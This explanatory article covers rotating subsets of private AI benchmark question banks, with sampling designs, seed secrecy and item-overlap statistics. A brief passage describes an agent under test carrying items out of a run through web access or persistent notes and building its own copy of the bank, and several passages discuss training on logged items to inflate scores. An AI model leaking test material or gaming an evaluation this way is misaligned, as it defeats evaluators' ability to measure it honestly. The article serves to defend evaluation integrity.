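# Rotating subsets of an evaluation so that no single run reveals the full test set

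## What is a rotating evaluation, and what does it hide?

A rotating evaluation is a test for AI models in which the evaluator keeps a large private set of questions and uses a different subset each time the test runs. Researchers mostly discuss the idea for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They measure these models' abilities using benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Rotation limits how much of a benchmark any single run reveals.

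Running an evaluation reveals its questions because a model has to receive a question to answer it. Most of the leading models run only on computers that their makers or a cloud company control, so an evaluator sends each question through the provider's application programming interface (API), the channel by which outside programs use the model. If the test is fixed, one complete run sends the text of every question through those computers, although the evaluator keeps the answer key and perhaps nobody at the provider looks at the questions.

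The danger is contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained or tuned on test items or on material derived from them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact contamination, where a test question appears word for word in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where it appears with superficial changes. Their example is a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, with and without an opening line about being a helpful code assistant. Researchers still disagree about whether altered copies should count, since it is hard to tell a model's recall from its reasoning. The effect on scores can be large. *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper on a Thai legal benchmark, cites GSM1k, a private remake of a public arithmetic test, on which several model families did up to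 13 percent worse than on the original.

### Terms and a running example

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 questions and gives a model 500 of them in each run. The model would answer 70% correctly if given all 5,000.

An item is a question or task together with its scoring rule. The bank, or full test set, contains all N items, here 5,000. A run is one administration of the evaluation to one model, and its subset is the n items drawn for it, here 500. The sampling fraction is n divided by N, or 10%. An item's exposure rate is the share of all runs in which it appears. If every item has the same chance in every draw, the exposure rate is close to the sampling fraction, so a given question appears in about one run in ten. Exposure puts an item within someone's reach, but contamination occurs only if the item is then used in training. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe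 a working system of this kind that draws 1,000 questions per run from a bank of about 220,000.

Rotation also hides the full-set score of 70% from the evaluator. A run of 500 items gives only an estimate of that score, and the estimate varies from draw to draw.

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the share of heads will usually miss 50% by a little. Variance measures that scatter as the average squared distance from the long-run value. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, every toss is 0.5 away from the long-run value of 0.5, so the variance of a single toss is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. Averaging over 100 independent tosses divides the variance by 100, to 0.0025. The square root of that, 0.05, is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the share of heads in 100 tosses and the true share. So 45 or 55 heads would be ordinary, but 70 would be a reason to check whether the coin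 is fair. Four times as many tosses would halve the standard error.

The model in the example behaves much like a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, so its score on one item has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dividing by the 500 items in a run and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.02, or two percentage points. Drawing from a bank of limited size makes this slightly smaller. Two runs could give scores of 68% and 72% even if the model had not changed.

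### Who sees a run

How much a subset hides depends on who is looking, and a run can have three quite different observers.

The provider, the company whose computers run the model, can log every prompt. From one run in the example, it can obtain the text of 500 items and the model's answers, but not the answer key, the marks or the other 4,500 items. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test, and conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than exams for humans do. People who sit an exam are unlikely to remember much of it, whereas every API call carries the full text of a question and gives someone another chance to store it.

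Some evaluators already treat logged questions as if they had leaked. Scale AI, a data-labelling company that ranks models on private question sets under the name SEAL, by default includes a model only if no model from the same developer has been prompted with the questions before. It makes exceptions for major launches, but grays those entries out and notes the risk. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes abstract reasoning puzzles, has a testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, that requires providers to agree to keep no data. It still calls the puzzles it sends to outside companies "Semi-Private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer screens, rules out private testing where the provider cannot give an adequate guarantee.

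Such agreements depend on the provider's terms, which can change at short notice. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that from June 9, 2026 it would keep prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, including those of organizations that previously had zero retention. The ARC Prize Foundation then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its private puzzles, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. Willing (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, that eligible customers could use the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November enterprise customers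 could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic said that it had wanted the data to detect misuse and has never trained on enterprise data without permission. That may well be true, but an outside evaluator has no easy way to check, and sending 500 items risks less than sending 5,000.

The developer, meaning whoever trained the model, is often also the provider and then sees everything just described. The roles are separate when someone else runs the model, such as an evaluator using its own machines. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a program that the American standards agency started in July 2026, tests volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment. A developer outside such an environment may see only a score. By rule, the *GUIGuard-Bench* evaluation service returns aggregate figures and withholds the model's answers to individual items. In the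 running example, the developer would learn that the model scored 71% but could not identify any of the questions. A developer can infer almost nothing about the items from a single score, but can infer more from a long series of scores.

Rotation also makes it impossible for this developer to tell whether a one-point gain came from a better model or an easier set of questions. Truong and colleagues consider this uncertainty an advantage. They draw on economic theory about people who put effort into adapting to the rule that scores them. In one such economic model, the best balance between accurate scoring and effort spent adapting requires some randomness in the rule. Changing the hidden test set between runs adds that randomness, since the same model can get different scores on two submissions. They grant that such results depend on the assumptions, in particular on whether those being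 scored are gaming the test or really improving.

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a file system. Like the provider, an agent under test sees all 500 items of its subset, and it may also see the files, instructions and error messages around them. A model without tools retains nothing from answering a question, but an agent can carry items out if it can send text to the web or write to a file that outlives the run. The ARC Prize Foundation leaves web search off because a model that searched for help with a puzzle could leak the puzzle to the web. For its newest, interactive tasks, the foundation does let a model keep notes throughout an environment, which is the small game it is playing. These notes do no harm if the evaluator wipes them afterwards, but if they persisted into the next run, the agent would start to build its own copy of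 the bank.

### Four other protections

Evaluators had other ways to protect a test before anyone rotated subsets, and they often combine them.

The simplest approach is a fixed private set, where the evaluator never publishes the questions and gives every model the same ones, which makes models easy to compare. SEAL works this way. If the evaluator in the example had written only 500 questions and kept them fixed, the first run would expose the entire test, and every later run would reuse it. The first run of a rotating evaluation also exposes 500 questions, but it leaves the other 4,500 unexposed.

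A public and hidden split divides the items once, publishes one part and scores models on the other. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that people find easy, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made of an original question and three variants. It released 28 whole families, or 112 prompts, and held back 432. Splitting by family matters because a published variant would reveal much about the hidden prompts in its family. *NitiBench+* follows a similar rule. It never publishes its 500-item test part, and it released 498 matched items, none of which shares a question with a test item. A split lets outsiders see what the questions look like and practise on them, but it doesn't stop a provider from logging the hidden part, which is sent in full in every run. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes an extra layer for that problem, with 120 semi-private tasks that have been sent to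 commercial APIs and a separate 120 that remain fully private for final competition scoring.

Under wholesale replacement, the evaluator discards questions after using them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, a system that makes a new private test every six months from recent arXiv preprints. A program takes a passage and asks the model to put its shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences, or pick the passage that comes next. After one round of testing, the makers publish the whole set and mark it as expired. Anyone can then check the old results, which they couldn't do if the questions were still in use. The drawback is that a program has to write the questions, and the ability to reorder sentences differs from what most people want to know about a model. Rankings on the three question types correlated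 at 0.61 to 0.76 with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, which is decent but incomplete agreement.

Replacement can also be gradual. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a secret question bank in which the operators retire a fixed fraction of the questions each round and write new ones. It also describes a stricter ideal, in which all models are tested at once on items that are never reused, but acknowledges that this makes models tested in different rounds harder to compare directly. In a purely rotating evaluation, by contrast, used items go back into the bank and may come up again.

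Finally, an evaluator can generate variants from templates. A template for an arithmetic problem fixes the story and leaves blanks for the names and numbers, which a program fills in with new values for every run. Truong and colleagues consider this especially useful for commercial models, because a provider that logs the prompts gets questions that will not recur in the same form. Liang and colleagues object that such benchmarks cover only narrow fields. A subtler weakness is that new numbers do not hide the template, so a model trained on enough logged variants could learn the method that solves all of them.

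### What can stay public

When questions are kept secret, outsiders have to take a score on trust. Truong and colleagues respond by separating a benchmark's content from its design. Content means the questions, the answer key, the rule that decides whether an answer matches the key, and the procedure that combines the marks into a score. Design means what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They argue for private content and public design, and they name "rotating hidden datasets" as one way to keep content private, since hiding the data once is not enough. The distinction is less clear for scoring, which their definition puts under content although they elsewhere list scoring criteria among the things to disclose. It is still useful for rotation because an evaluator can publish the size of the question bank, its topics and the sampling method without revealing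 any questions, provided that nobody can predict the draw.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, come close to this division without rotating anything. They published their prompts, their procedures for writing items and a set of sample questions that never counted towards a score, but they keep the live items private. By August 2026 they had tested 53 models in 82 configurations, and each grammar run sent the same sentences. They use terms that exclude training or retention where a provider offers them, and standard terms otherwise. "We do not currently rotate the item set," they write, acknowledging that exposure therefore accumulates.

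They think the damage is limited because providers receive the sentences without labels. Half of the sentences are correct, and their order doesn't show which, so working out the answers would take professional linguistic analysis. This protects well against accidental contamination, where a log ends up in a training set, but less well against a company that wants high scores and can afford linguists.

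Rotation would not be a quick fix for M-GATE, because each task has only 100 items per language. If each run used a tenth of them, as in the running example, it would have only ten per language, and Burkert and colleagues treat small differences between models' grammar scores as sampling noise even with all 100. To rotate at that rate and keep runs at their present length, they would need about 1,000 items per language for each task, and linguists wrote the existing grammar sentences by hand.

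## How is the subset for each run chosen?

Once the bank is large enough, the evaluator has to decide which items go into each run. Survey statisticians and exam boards worked out most of the options long before language models existed. Five designs are easiest to compare on a toy bank of 12 items, from which each run uses four. The items cover two topics at two levels of difficulty:

| | Easy | Hard |
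|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| History | 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12 |

### A simple random draw

The evaluator shuffles the 12 numbers and takes the first four, say 9, 2, 11 and 5. After the run, all four go back into the bank, and the evaluator reshuffles for the next run. There are 495 possible subsets of four, all equally likely, and each item has a one in three chance of being chosen. Statisticians call this drawing without replacement, because no item can come up twice within a run. If the evaluator instead made four separate picks from the full 12, about 43% of runs would contain a repeated item.

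The idea goes back to 1955, when F. M. Lord introduced "randomly parallel" tests, as Foster notes in *An Annotated Bibliography*, compiled for the test-security company Caveon.

If the shuffle is truly random, an outsider can't use the last run to predict which items come next. Every item, including the four that just appeared, again has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. The main weakness is that some runs are lopsided. In the toy bank, 6% of runs take all four items from one topic, and a quarter contain no hard chemistry question. Larger runs even this out for large topics but not for small ones. In the running example, where each run takes 500 of 5,000 items, a topic with 50 items contributes five on average, but about one run in 200 has none.

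### Keeping the draw secret

Computers usually make such draws with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. If an evaluator uses the date or the run number as the seed, anyone with the sampling code can predict which positions in the bank will come up next. This becomes a problem if a provider has logged earlier runs, because it could recompute those draws too, match its logged questions to positions, and learn which of them are about to return.

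Something like this may have happened at the Montreal casino in April 1994. The Toronto Star's *'Computer nerd' outsmarts casino* (1994) reported that a computer consultant won a $200,000 keno jackpot twice in a row, and that the casino then shut the game down. Wikipedia's *Montreal Casino* says that there were three wins, and that the machine restarted every morning from the same seed and so repeated its numbers. That explanation is thinly documented, but a machine reset in this way would be predictable.

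Some organizers fix the seed so that everyone faces the same conditions. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes a test of how fast computer systems run trained models. A program generates the queries from a fixed official seed, and the rules forbid tuning a system to that seed. To detect violations, reviewers can measure the speed again with other seeds.

The evaluator doesn't need to publish the seed for a rotating evaluation. They can take a fresh one from the operating system's cryptographic random generator just before each run and store it privately so that they can repeat the draw later. The seed should also be long, because a 32-bit seed has only about four billion possible values, and someone who knows which positions were drawn can have a computer try them all until one reproduces the draw.

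### A stratified draw

A stratified draw prevents lopsided runs. The evaluator groups the bank's items into strata by topic and difficulty, then draws separately from each stratum. In the toy bank, each of the four cells in the table is a stratum, and a run takes one item from each, for example 3, 4, 8 and 12. Every item still has a one-in-three chance of being drawn, but only 81 of the 495 subsets can now occur. Stratifying can also make scores steadier from run to run. An outsider who knows the plan can predict the next run's mix of topics and difficulties, but not which items it will use. Caveon's *Randomly Parallel Tests* traces the name "stratified-parallel" tests to a 1965 paper by Rajaratnam, Cronbach and Gleser.

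The design goes wrong when a stratum has too few items. If items 11 and 12 are faulty and the evaluator removes them, item 10 will appear in every run, because each run must include a hard history question and item 10 is the only one left.

LLMEval-Fair, the system with about 220,000 questions, has a milder version of this problem. For each run, Zhang and colleagues take about 100 questions from each of ten disciplines and split them among question types and sub-disciplines in proportion to their share of the stock. Medicine has 109,974 questions and military science has 1,187, so a typical medical question has about a 0.09% chance of appearing in a run, while a typical military science question has about an 8.4% chance, over 90 times as high.

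The study has collected more than 180,000 data points. If each is one answer and a tenth of them concern military science, the average military question has been asked about 15 times, even though the whole bank holds more questions than the study has answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a control against reusing questions within or across sessions, but with so few military questions, it can hardly have prevented reuse across all the models they tested.

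Drawing from each discipline in proportion to its size would give every question the same chance of being chosen. But medicine would then fill half the test, and military science would get about five questions in a thousand, too few for a useful score of its own. Writing more military questions or merging small disciplines with related ones would be better. Equal quotas also make a plain average count every discipline equally, so it no longer estimates the share of the bank that the model would answer correctly unless the evaluator reweights the disciplines by size.

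### Matched forms used in turn

The evaluator can also divide the whole bank once into forms of similar content and difficulty, then use the forms in turn. Assigning the items in each cell of the toy table to the three forms in turn gives form A (1, 4, 7, 10), form B (2, 5, 8, 11) and form C (3, 6, 9, 12). The first three runs use A, B and C, and the fourth starts again with A. Each item appears in a third of all runs, but for anyone who knows the schedule, its chance of appearing in a particular run is either 0 or 100%.

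This lets experts review every form before use, and no item repeats until the evaluator has used the whole bank. *A Review of Uniform Test Assembly Methods for e-Testing* (Ishii and Ueno, 2015) reports that an international standard, ISO/IEC 23988:2007, recommends that high-stakes exams use forms with different items but equivalent specifications.

The main danger is that a whole form leaks at once. An outsider who has logged the first three runs knows everything in the fourth. Picking the form at random each time doesn't remove this danger. Someone who has seen form A will recognize an average of one and a third items in the next run, the same as with a simple random draw. But the chance that they recognize the entire run is 1 in 3, compared with 1 in 495 for the simple draw. *Test Administration Models* (Becker and Bergstrom, 2013) makes the same point about human exams, where a cheat only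 has to memorize one form to gain a significant advantage. *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools* (Zhang and Chang, 2005) works out the conditions under which several pools protect better than one when test takers share questions, and proposes an adjusted scheme that protects better than either a single pool or several.

Matching forms by eye works for 12 items but not for thousands. *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing* (Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden, 2002) describes a method for adaptive exams, in which a computer picks each question based on the answers so far. Without limits, the computer keeps choosing the same few informative questions, so many exam programs rotate several smaller pools. Scores and pass decisions then have to be comparable across pools, as Wang et al. (2022) point out in *Evaluation of Comparability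 of Scores and Passing Decisions*.

The method describes each item by two numbers: its difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the item separates people just below that difficulty from people just above it. The distance between items i and j is

|aᵢ − aⱼ| + w|bᵢ − bⱼ|

where w corrects for the different scales of the two numbers. In the first stage, a program sorts the items into sets so that the distances within sets are as small as possible. With four pools, each set has four items. A quick way to do this is to build the tightest set first, then the next tightest from what remains, but this leaves badly matched items for the end. The alternative is simulated annealing. The program starts with rough sets and swaps items between them at random. It keeps every swap that improves the match and occasionally accepts a worse one, which stops it from getting stuck.

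In the second stage, the program assigns the items in each set to different pools. It can do this at random or by comparing how informative the pools are, meaning how precisely each pool's items together measure people at a given ability. The more exact version checks several levels of ability and looks for the assignment that minimizes the largest gap between any two pools. Extra rules can balance question types and word counts. In the toy bank, if items 1, 4, 7 and 10 were the most informative in their cells, Form A would measure more precisely than B or C. Swapping 4 with 5 and 7 with 9 would spread the most informative items across the forms.

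Ariel and colleagues tested the method on 2,131 items from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), using 24-item adaptive tests and 1,000 simulated test takers per condition. When the computer could choose from the whole bank, the most popular item appeared in every test. With four non-overlapping pools, every item appeared in fewer than 30% of tests. Much of that improvement comes from the split itself, because an item in one of four pools can reach only about a quarter of test takers. Around 1,500 items were never used under any of these arrangements.

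Choosing questions from the pools instead of the whole bank slightly increased both bias (the average error in one direction) and mean squared error (the average of the squared errors), because the computer had fewer good questions to choose from. Ariel and colleagues considered the differences small for practical purposes. They also suggest using whichever version of each stage is easiest, because the quick and careful versions performed about equally well.

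They then tried six and eight overlapping pools, where an item can belong to more than one. They aimed to even out use by putting frequently used items in few pools and rarely used ones in many. One rule assigned items by discrimination, putting the most discriminating in one pool, the next group in two, and so on. The other used exposure rates from the earlier simulation, putting items above 0.5 in one pool and the rest in every pool. Exposure became slightly more even than with separate pools. The exposure-based rule evened it out more, but with slightly more bias and error. Ariel and colleagues thought that a slightly longer test could make up for this.

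An AI evaluation that gives the model every item in a form has little reason to copy the overlapping pools. No items are underused, and overlap would let someone who had logged one form recognize parts of another.

### A new form for every run

In linear-on-the-fly testing (LOFT), a computer assembles a new fixed-length form for each candidate, usually before the first question. It follows rules about content and difficulty but doesn't take the candidate's ability into account. Becker and Bergstrom trace the method to 1979, when the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body, adopted it for the first nationwide computer-based exam. In an AI evaluation, each run of a model would count as a separate candidate.

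Suppose the rules for the toy bank require each subset to have two chemistry items and two history items, and two of the four must be easy and two hard. The rules also forbid items 1 and 2 from appearing together, because they are versions of the same question. Of the 495 possible subsets, 96 satisfy the rules. A program can draw four items at random and redraw whenever they break a rule. About one draw in five gives a valid subset.

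All 96 valid forms are then equally likely, which is the definition of a uniform method in *Uniform Test Assembly* (Belov, 2007). The chance of being selected still differs slightly between items: 31% for items 1 and 2, 34% for items 3 to 9, and 32% for items 10 to 12. Other rules can have much larger effects. With a limit of 800 words per form, for example, a 900-word item would never appear. Becker and Bergstrom warn that a LOFT bank may contain such unused items.

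With dozens of rules, almost every random draw would break at least one. Exam boards therefore often use integer programming, a mathematical method for finding a combination of items that satisfies all the rules. *Applications of Uniform Test Assembly for the LSAT*, a report from the Law School Admission Council, proves that this method cannot guarantee every valid form an equal chance of being chosen, and presents an algorithm that can.

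Some items end up in too many forms, which Ueno, Fuchimoto and Ueno (2021) describe in *Uniform Test Assembly with Lower Item Exposure Using Integer Programming* as a common problem when building equivalent forms. It can be managed by controlling the overlap between successive forms. Lin (2010) added such a control in *Controlling Test Overlap Rate in Automated Assembly of Multiple Equivalent Test Forms*, and in most conditions it brought average overlap to an acceptable level without breaking the content rules.

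An outsider who knows the rules can predict the mix of topics and guess that scarce types of item will recur. LOFT mainly fails when the rules require more than the item bank can supply. In *An Investigation of Approaches to Computerizing the GRE Subject Tests*, Stocking, Smith and Swanson (2000) tried LOFT and adaptive designs on the mathematics and biology tests used in American graduate admissions. Some versions met minimum measurement standards, but none could meet the full content plan, and none offered strong support for security if people could take the test at any time. Among other changes, they recommended writing more items and shortening the tests.

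LOFT also means nobody reviews a complete form before the candidate gets it, so one question might reveal the answer to another. This matters less for a language model if the evaluator sends each question in a separate conversation.

### A rotating panel

A rotating panel repeats some items on purpose. The best-known example is the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind American unemployment figures, which covers about 60,000 eligible homes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey* explains the pattern, which dates from July 1953. The households are split into eight groups of roughly equal size. Each group answers for four months in a row, is left out for eight, answers for another four and then leaves the survey permanently. Each month, one group starts and another returns, so three quarters of the sample is the same as in the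 previous month, and half is the same as a year earlier.

Changes in employment are easier to measure because much of the sample is the same in both months. Replacing the rest spares households from answering indefinitely, and the U.S. Department of Commerce describes this as constant replenishment "without excessive burden to respondents".

The toy bank can use a simpler panel. The evaluator secretly shuffles the items once, for example into the order 7, 2, 12, 5, 9, 4, 1, 10, 3, 8, 6, 11. The first run uses 7, 2, 12 and 5. The second drops 7 and 2 and adds 9 and 4, and the third drops 12 and 5 and adds 1 and 10. The cycle repeats after six runs. Each item appears in two of the six, so its long-run chance of being used is still one third, but its chance in the next run depends on its history. From the second run on, an item that has just been added is certain to appear in the next run, and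 one that has just appeared twice in a row is certain to be left out.

This makes a panel the easiest of the five designs to predict from only two runs. An outsider who compares them can see which items are new and so knows half of the third run in advance. If the evaluator in the running example copied the survey's pattern, 375 of the 500 items would carry over to the next run. A developer could train on those 375 items before then to raise its model's score, an incentive that surveyed households don't have. The evaluator could at least look for signs of this by comparing the model's score on the repeated items with its score on new ones of similar difficulty.

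Copying the survey fully would also require the evaluator to write about 63 new items for every run, because one eighth of the survey's sample is new each month and never returns after its eight interviews.

### Near-duplicates in different runs

Any of these designs can reveal more than it appears to if the bank contains several versions of the same question, because a provider that has logged one version knows most of what is in the others. In the earlier example, items 1 and 2 each have a 33% chance of appearing in a simple random draw, but the chance that at least one of them appears is 58%. In the stratified draw it is 67%, because they share a stratum.

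LLMEval-Fair contains many versions of the same question. Zhang and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into as many fill-in-the-blank questions as it had options, and broke longer exercises into true-or-false statements. This expanded 78,009 original questions to 228,604, or about three per original. The originals and their versions are in the same pool, so two models may get different versions of the same question.

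Matched forms can make the problem worse. Two versions of a question usually have similar difficulty and discrimination, so the method of Ariel and colleagues is likely to put them in the same set and then has to assign them to different pools. This is sensible for a human exam, because no candidate gets the same question twice, but a provider that logs every run would collect one version after another.

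The evaluator can avoid this by recording which items were made from the same template, passage, repository or original question, and treating each such group as a unit. Each draw selects groups, then takes one item from each. If the evaluator rests or retires an item, it does the same with the whole group. The bank is smaller when counted in groups. LLMEval-Fair would have 78,009 units to rotate, about a third of its advertised size.

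## How quickly do repeated runs reveal the whole bank?

In the running example, a provider that logs one run has 500 of the 5,000 items. The second log adds slightly fewer new items because some repeat from the first. How quickly the provider collects the whole bank depends on how the evaluator draws the subsets.

### Coverage after several runs

In a simple random draw, each item has a 10% chance of appearing in a run and a 90% chance of staying out. The evaluator reshuffles the whole bank every time, so the chance that an item stays out of two runs is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that it stays out of k runs is 0.9 multiplied by itself k times. This holds for every item, so the coverage an observer can expect after k runs is

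1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

Here k includes only the runs this observer has seen. A provider with three models, each tested once a quarter, sees 12 runs a year, no matter how many other companies the evaluator tests.

The table compares this with two other designs, for someone who sees every run. In the last column, the evaluator tests ten models per round and gives all ten the same subset.

| Runs seen | Independent random draws | Non-overlapping subsets | One random subset per round of ten models |
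|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 100% | 19% |
| 80 | 99.98% | 100% | 57% |

With independent draws, most of the exposure comes early. An observer sees 500 new items in the first run, about 174 in the eleventh and about 61 in the twenty-first. Early leaks also have the most time to do harm. *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006), a study of computerized exams for people, found that organized theft of questions could do very severe damage, especially when the thieves took the test soon after an item pool came into use.

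The formula gives the average number of items seen, but with a bank this large the actual number stays close to it. After ten runs, it typically differs from the expected 3,257 by about 21.

The last few items take a long time to appear. An observer has seen 95% of the bank after 29 runs, but the expected number of unseen items drops below one only after 81. Even then, there is a 63% chance that at least one item is still unseen. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys cereal boxes until they have every coupon in a set. *Asymptotic Results for Uniform Group Drawing in the Coupon Collector's Problem* (Berend and Sher, 2026) gives a formula for the average number of boxes needed when each box holds several different coupons. For the running example, the formula gives about 87 runs. If each run used half the bank, the average would be about 14.

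### The same bank under other schedules

Non-overlapping subsets work like the matched forms used in turn, with every item new for the first ten runs and familiar from the eleventh on. Independent draws leave about 1,743 items unseen after ten runs because the same number of places go to repeated items. An evaluator who plans to run the test ten times and then discard the bank should choose non-overlapping subsets. For a test with no planned end, independent draws avoid the sudden change from all new items to all familiar ones at run eleven.

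Picking one of ten fixed forms at random for each run gives the same average coverage as independent draws, but an observer sees the whole bank much sooner because there are only ten forms to collect. Collecting them all takes 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) runs on average, or about 29.

Sharing one subset among all the models in a round slows exposure the most. With ten models per round, eighty runs use only eight subsets and reveal 57% of the bank, whereas eighty independent draws would leave about one item unseen. Sharing also makes models easier to compare. But because every model in a round gets the same questions, a leak from the first run could spoil the other nine. The evaluator should therefore test all ten models within a short time.

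### How many items two runs share

In the toy bank of 12 items, suppose the first run used items 9, 2, 11 and 5. Of the 495 possible subsets for the second run, 70 repeat none of those four items, 224 repeat one, 168 repeat two, 32 repeat three, and one repeats all four. The 168 comes from multiplying the six ways to pick two of the four old items by the 28 ways to pick two of the eight others. The number of repeated items follows a hypergeometric distribution. For subsets of n items from a bank of N, the average number of repeats is n²/N.

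In the running example, two runs share an average of 500² / 5,000 = 50 items, which is 10% of each run and equal to the sampling fraction. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is about 6.4 items, so most pairs of runs share between 37 and 63 items.

Chang and Zhang (2002), in *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, extended the result to larger groups. They proved that if every item has the same chance of selection, the number of items shared by a randomly chosen group of test takers of any size also follows the hypergeometric family. Two runs share 50 items on average, and a third run has a 10% chance of including each of those, so three runs share an average of five items and four runs share an average of 0.5. Chang and Zhang offer such figures as benchmarks for exams whose selection is not purely random, since an exam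 board needs to know the lowest overlap it could achieve before it sets a limit.

### Uneven exposure increases overlap

Many designs use some items more than others. *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* (Chen, Ankenmann and Spray, 1999) shows how to calculate the average overlap from the exposure rates alone, without comparing every pair of tests. An item that appears in m tests is shared by m(m − 1)/2 pairs of them. Adding this up over all items gives the total number of shared items across all pairs, and dividing that total by the number of pairs and by the test length gives the average overlap.

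Their example has a bank of ten items and four tests of five items each:

| Test | Items |
|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 4, 7, 8 |
| Second | 1, 3, 4, 6, 2 |
| Third | 7, 9, 2, 5, 8 |
| Fourth | 8, 7, 1, 3, 2 |

Item 2 is in all four tests, so all six pairs of tests share it. Items 7 and 8 are in three tests each, so three pairs share each of them. Items 1, 3, 4 and 5 are in two tests each, so one pair shares each of them. No pair shares any other item. The total is 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 shared items. Each test has five items, so the six pairs could share at most 30, and the average overlap is 16/30, or 53%.

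When there are many tests, the calculation reduces to a short formula:

average overlap = mean exposure rate + (variance of exposure rates / mean exposure rate)

The mean exposure rate is always n/N, however the evaluator chooses the items, because every run uses n of the N items in the bank. In the example it is 5/10, or 0.5. The exposure rates range from 0 for item 10 to 1 for item 2, and their variance is 0.075. The formula therefore gives 0.5 + 0.075/0.5 = 0.65, or 65%, well above the true 53%.

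The gap arises because the formula in effect also pairs each test with itself, which counts as complete overlap. This hardly matters with thousands of exam candidates, but AI evaluations may have only a few runs. After 20 random runs in the running example, the short formula gives about 14.5%, although the true average is 10%. The correction is to multiply the result by the number of runs, subtract 1, and divide by the number of runs minus 1. For the four tests, (4 × 0.65 − 1)/3 gives 53% again. An evaluator who wants to check whether a draw is behaving as planned also needs a margin of error for the observed overlap. *The Asymptotic Distribution of Average Test Overlap Rate in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Choe and Chang, 2019) provides the theory for one.

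Because a variance cannot be negative, average overlap over many runs cannot fall below n/N, so a limit on overlap sets a minimum size for the bank. Chen and colleagues cite a recommendation by W. D. Way that tests used for college admission should overlap by no more than 15% on average. Under that limit, N must be at least n/0.15, or about 6.7 times the length of the test, which is 3,334 items for a run of 500. A 10% limit requires 5,000 items, the size of the bank in the running example, so that bank would meet the limit only if every item had the same exposure rate. Non-overlapping subsets have zero overlap within one cycle, but the average rises towards 10% as the cycles repeat.

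A bank of the minimum size is enough only if questions are selected evenly. In one simulation of adaptive tests cited by Chen and colleagues, doubling the bank from 360 to 720 questions reduced overlap only from 37% to 34%, because the computer kept choosing the same ones.

Quotas can cause the same problem without any adaptive selection. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 items are about chemistry, and the evaluator draws 250 chemistry items and 250 others for each run. A chemistry item then has an exposure rate of 50%, and any other item about 5.6%. Lin gives the expected overlap for such draws by applying n²/N to each topic and adding the results. Two runs are expected to share 125 chemistry items (250²/500) and about 14 others (250²/4,500), for a total of 139 instead of the 50 expected without quotas. In LLMEval-Fair, which takes about 100 questions from each discipline, two runs would share about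 eight military science questions on average, but only about one pair of runs in eleven would share a medical question.

The average also doesn't show how much the overlap varies between pairs of tests. If the first two tests in the small example exchange items 3 and 5, every exposure rate and the average overlap of 53% stay the same. But the number of items shared by a pair ranges from one to four before the exchange and from two to four afterwards. Chen and colleagues conclude that exposure rates alone do not determine this variation, so an evaluator concerned about the pair of runs with the most overlap has to compare the runs directly.

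### What everyone saw and what anyone saw

*Investigating the relationship between item exposure and test overlap* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of overlap for groups of more than two people. Item sharing is the number of items that everyone in a group received, and item pooling is the number of one person's items that also appeared in any of a group's tests. As the group grows, sharing shrinks and pooling increases. The table shows both for the next run in the running example.

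| Earlier runs seen | Items of the next run that were in all of them | Items of the next run that were in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 136 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 205 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 326 |
| 20 | practically 0 | 439 |

An evaluator who reported only sharing could truthfully say that practically no item appears in all ten runs, but someone who had observed those runs would recognize about 65% of the next one. Contamination depends on pooling, whether one provider collects its own logs or several observers combine theirs. Zhang and Chang likewise used the number of compromised items a test taker could expect to meet to compare ways of dividing up a bank.

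Lin also distinguishes unordered pooling, which compares a test with any others in the group, from ordered pooling, which compares it only with earlier ones. The ordered version suits AI evaluations because a provider cannot train on a log it doesn't have yet. Over the first 20 random runs, 56% of all the items served would have appeared in an earlier run. With non-overlapping subsets the figure is 50%, because every item is new in the first ten runs and a repeat in the next ten.

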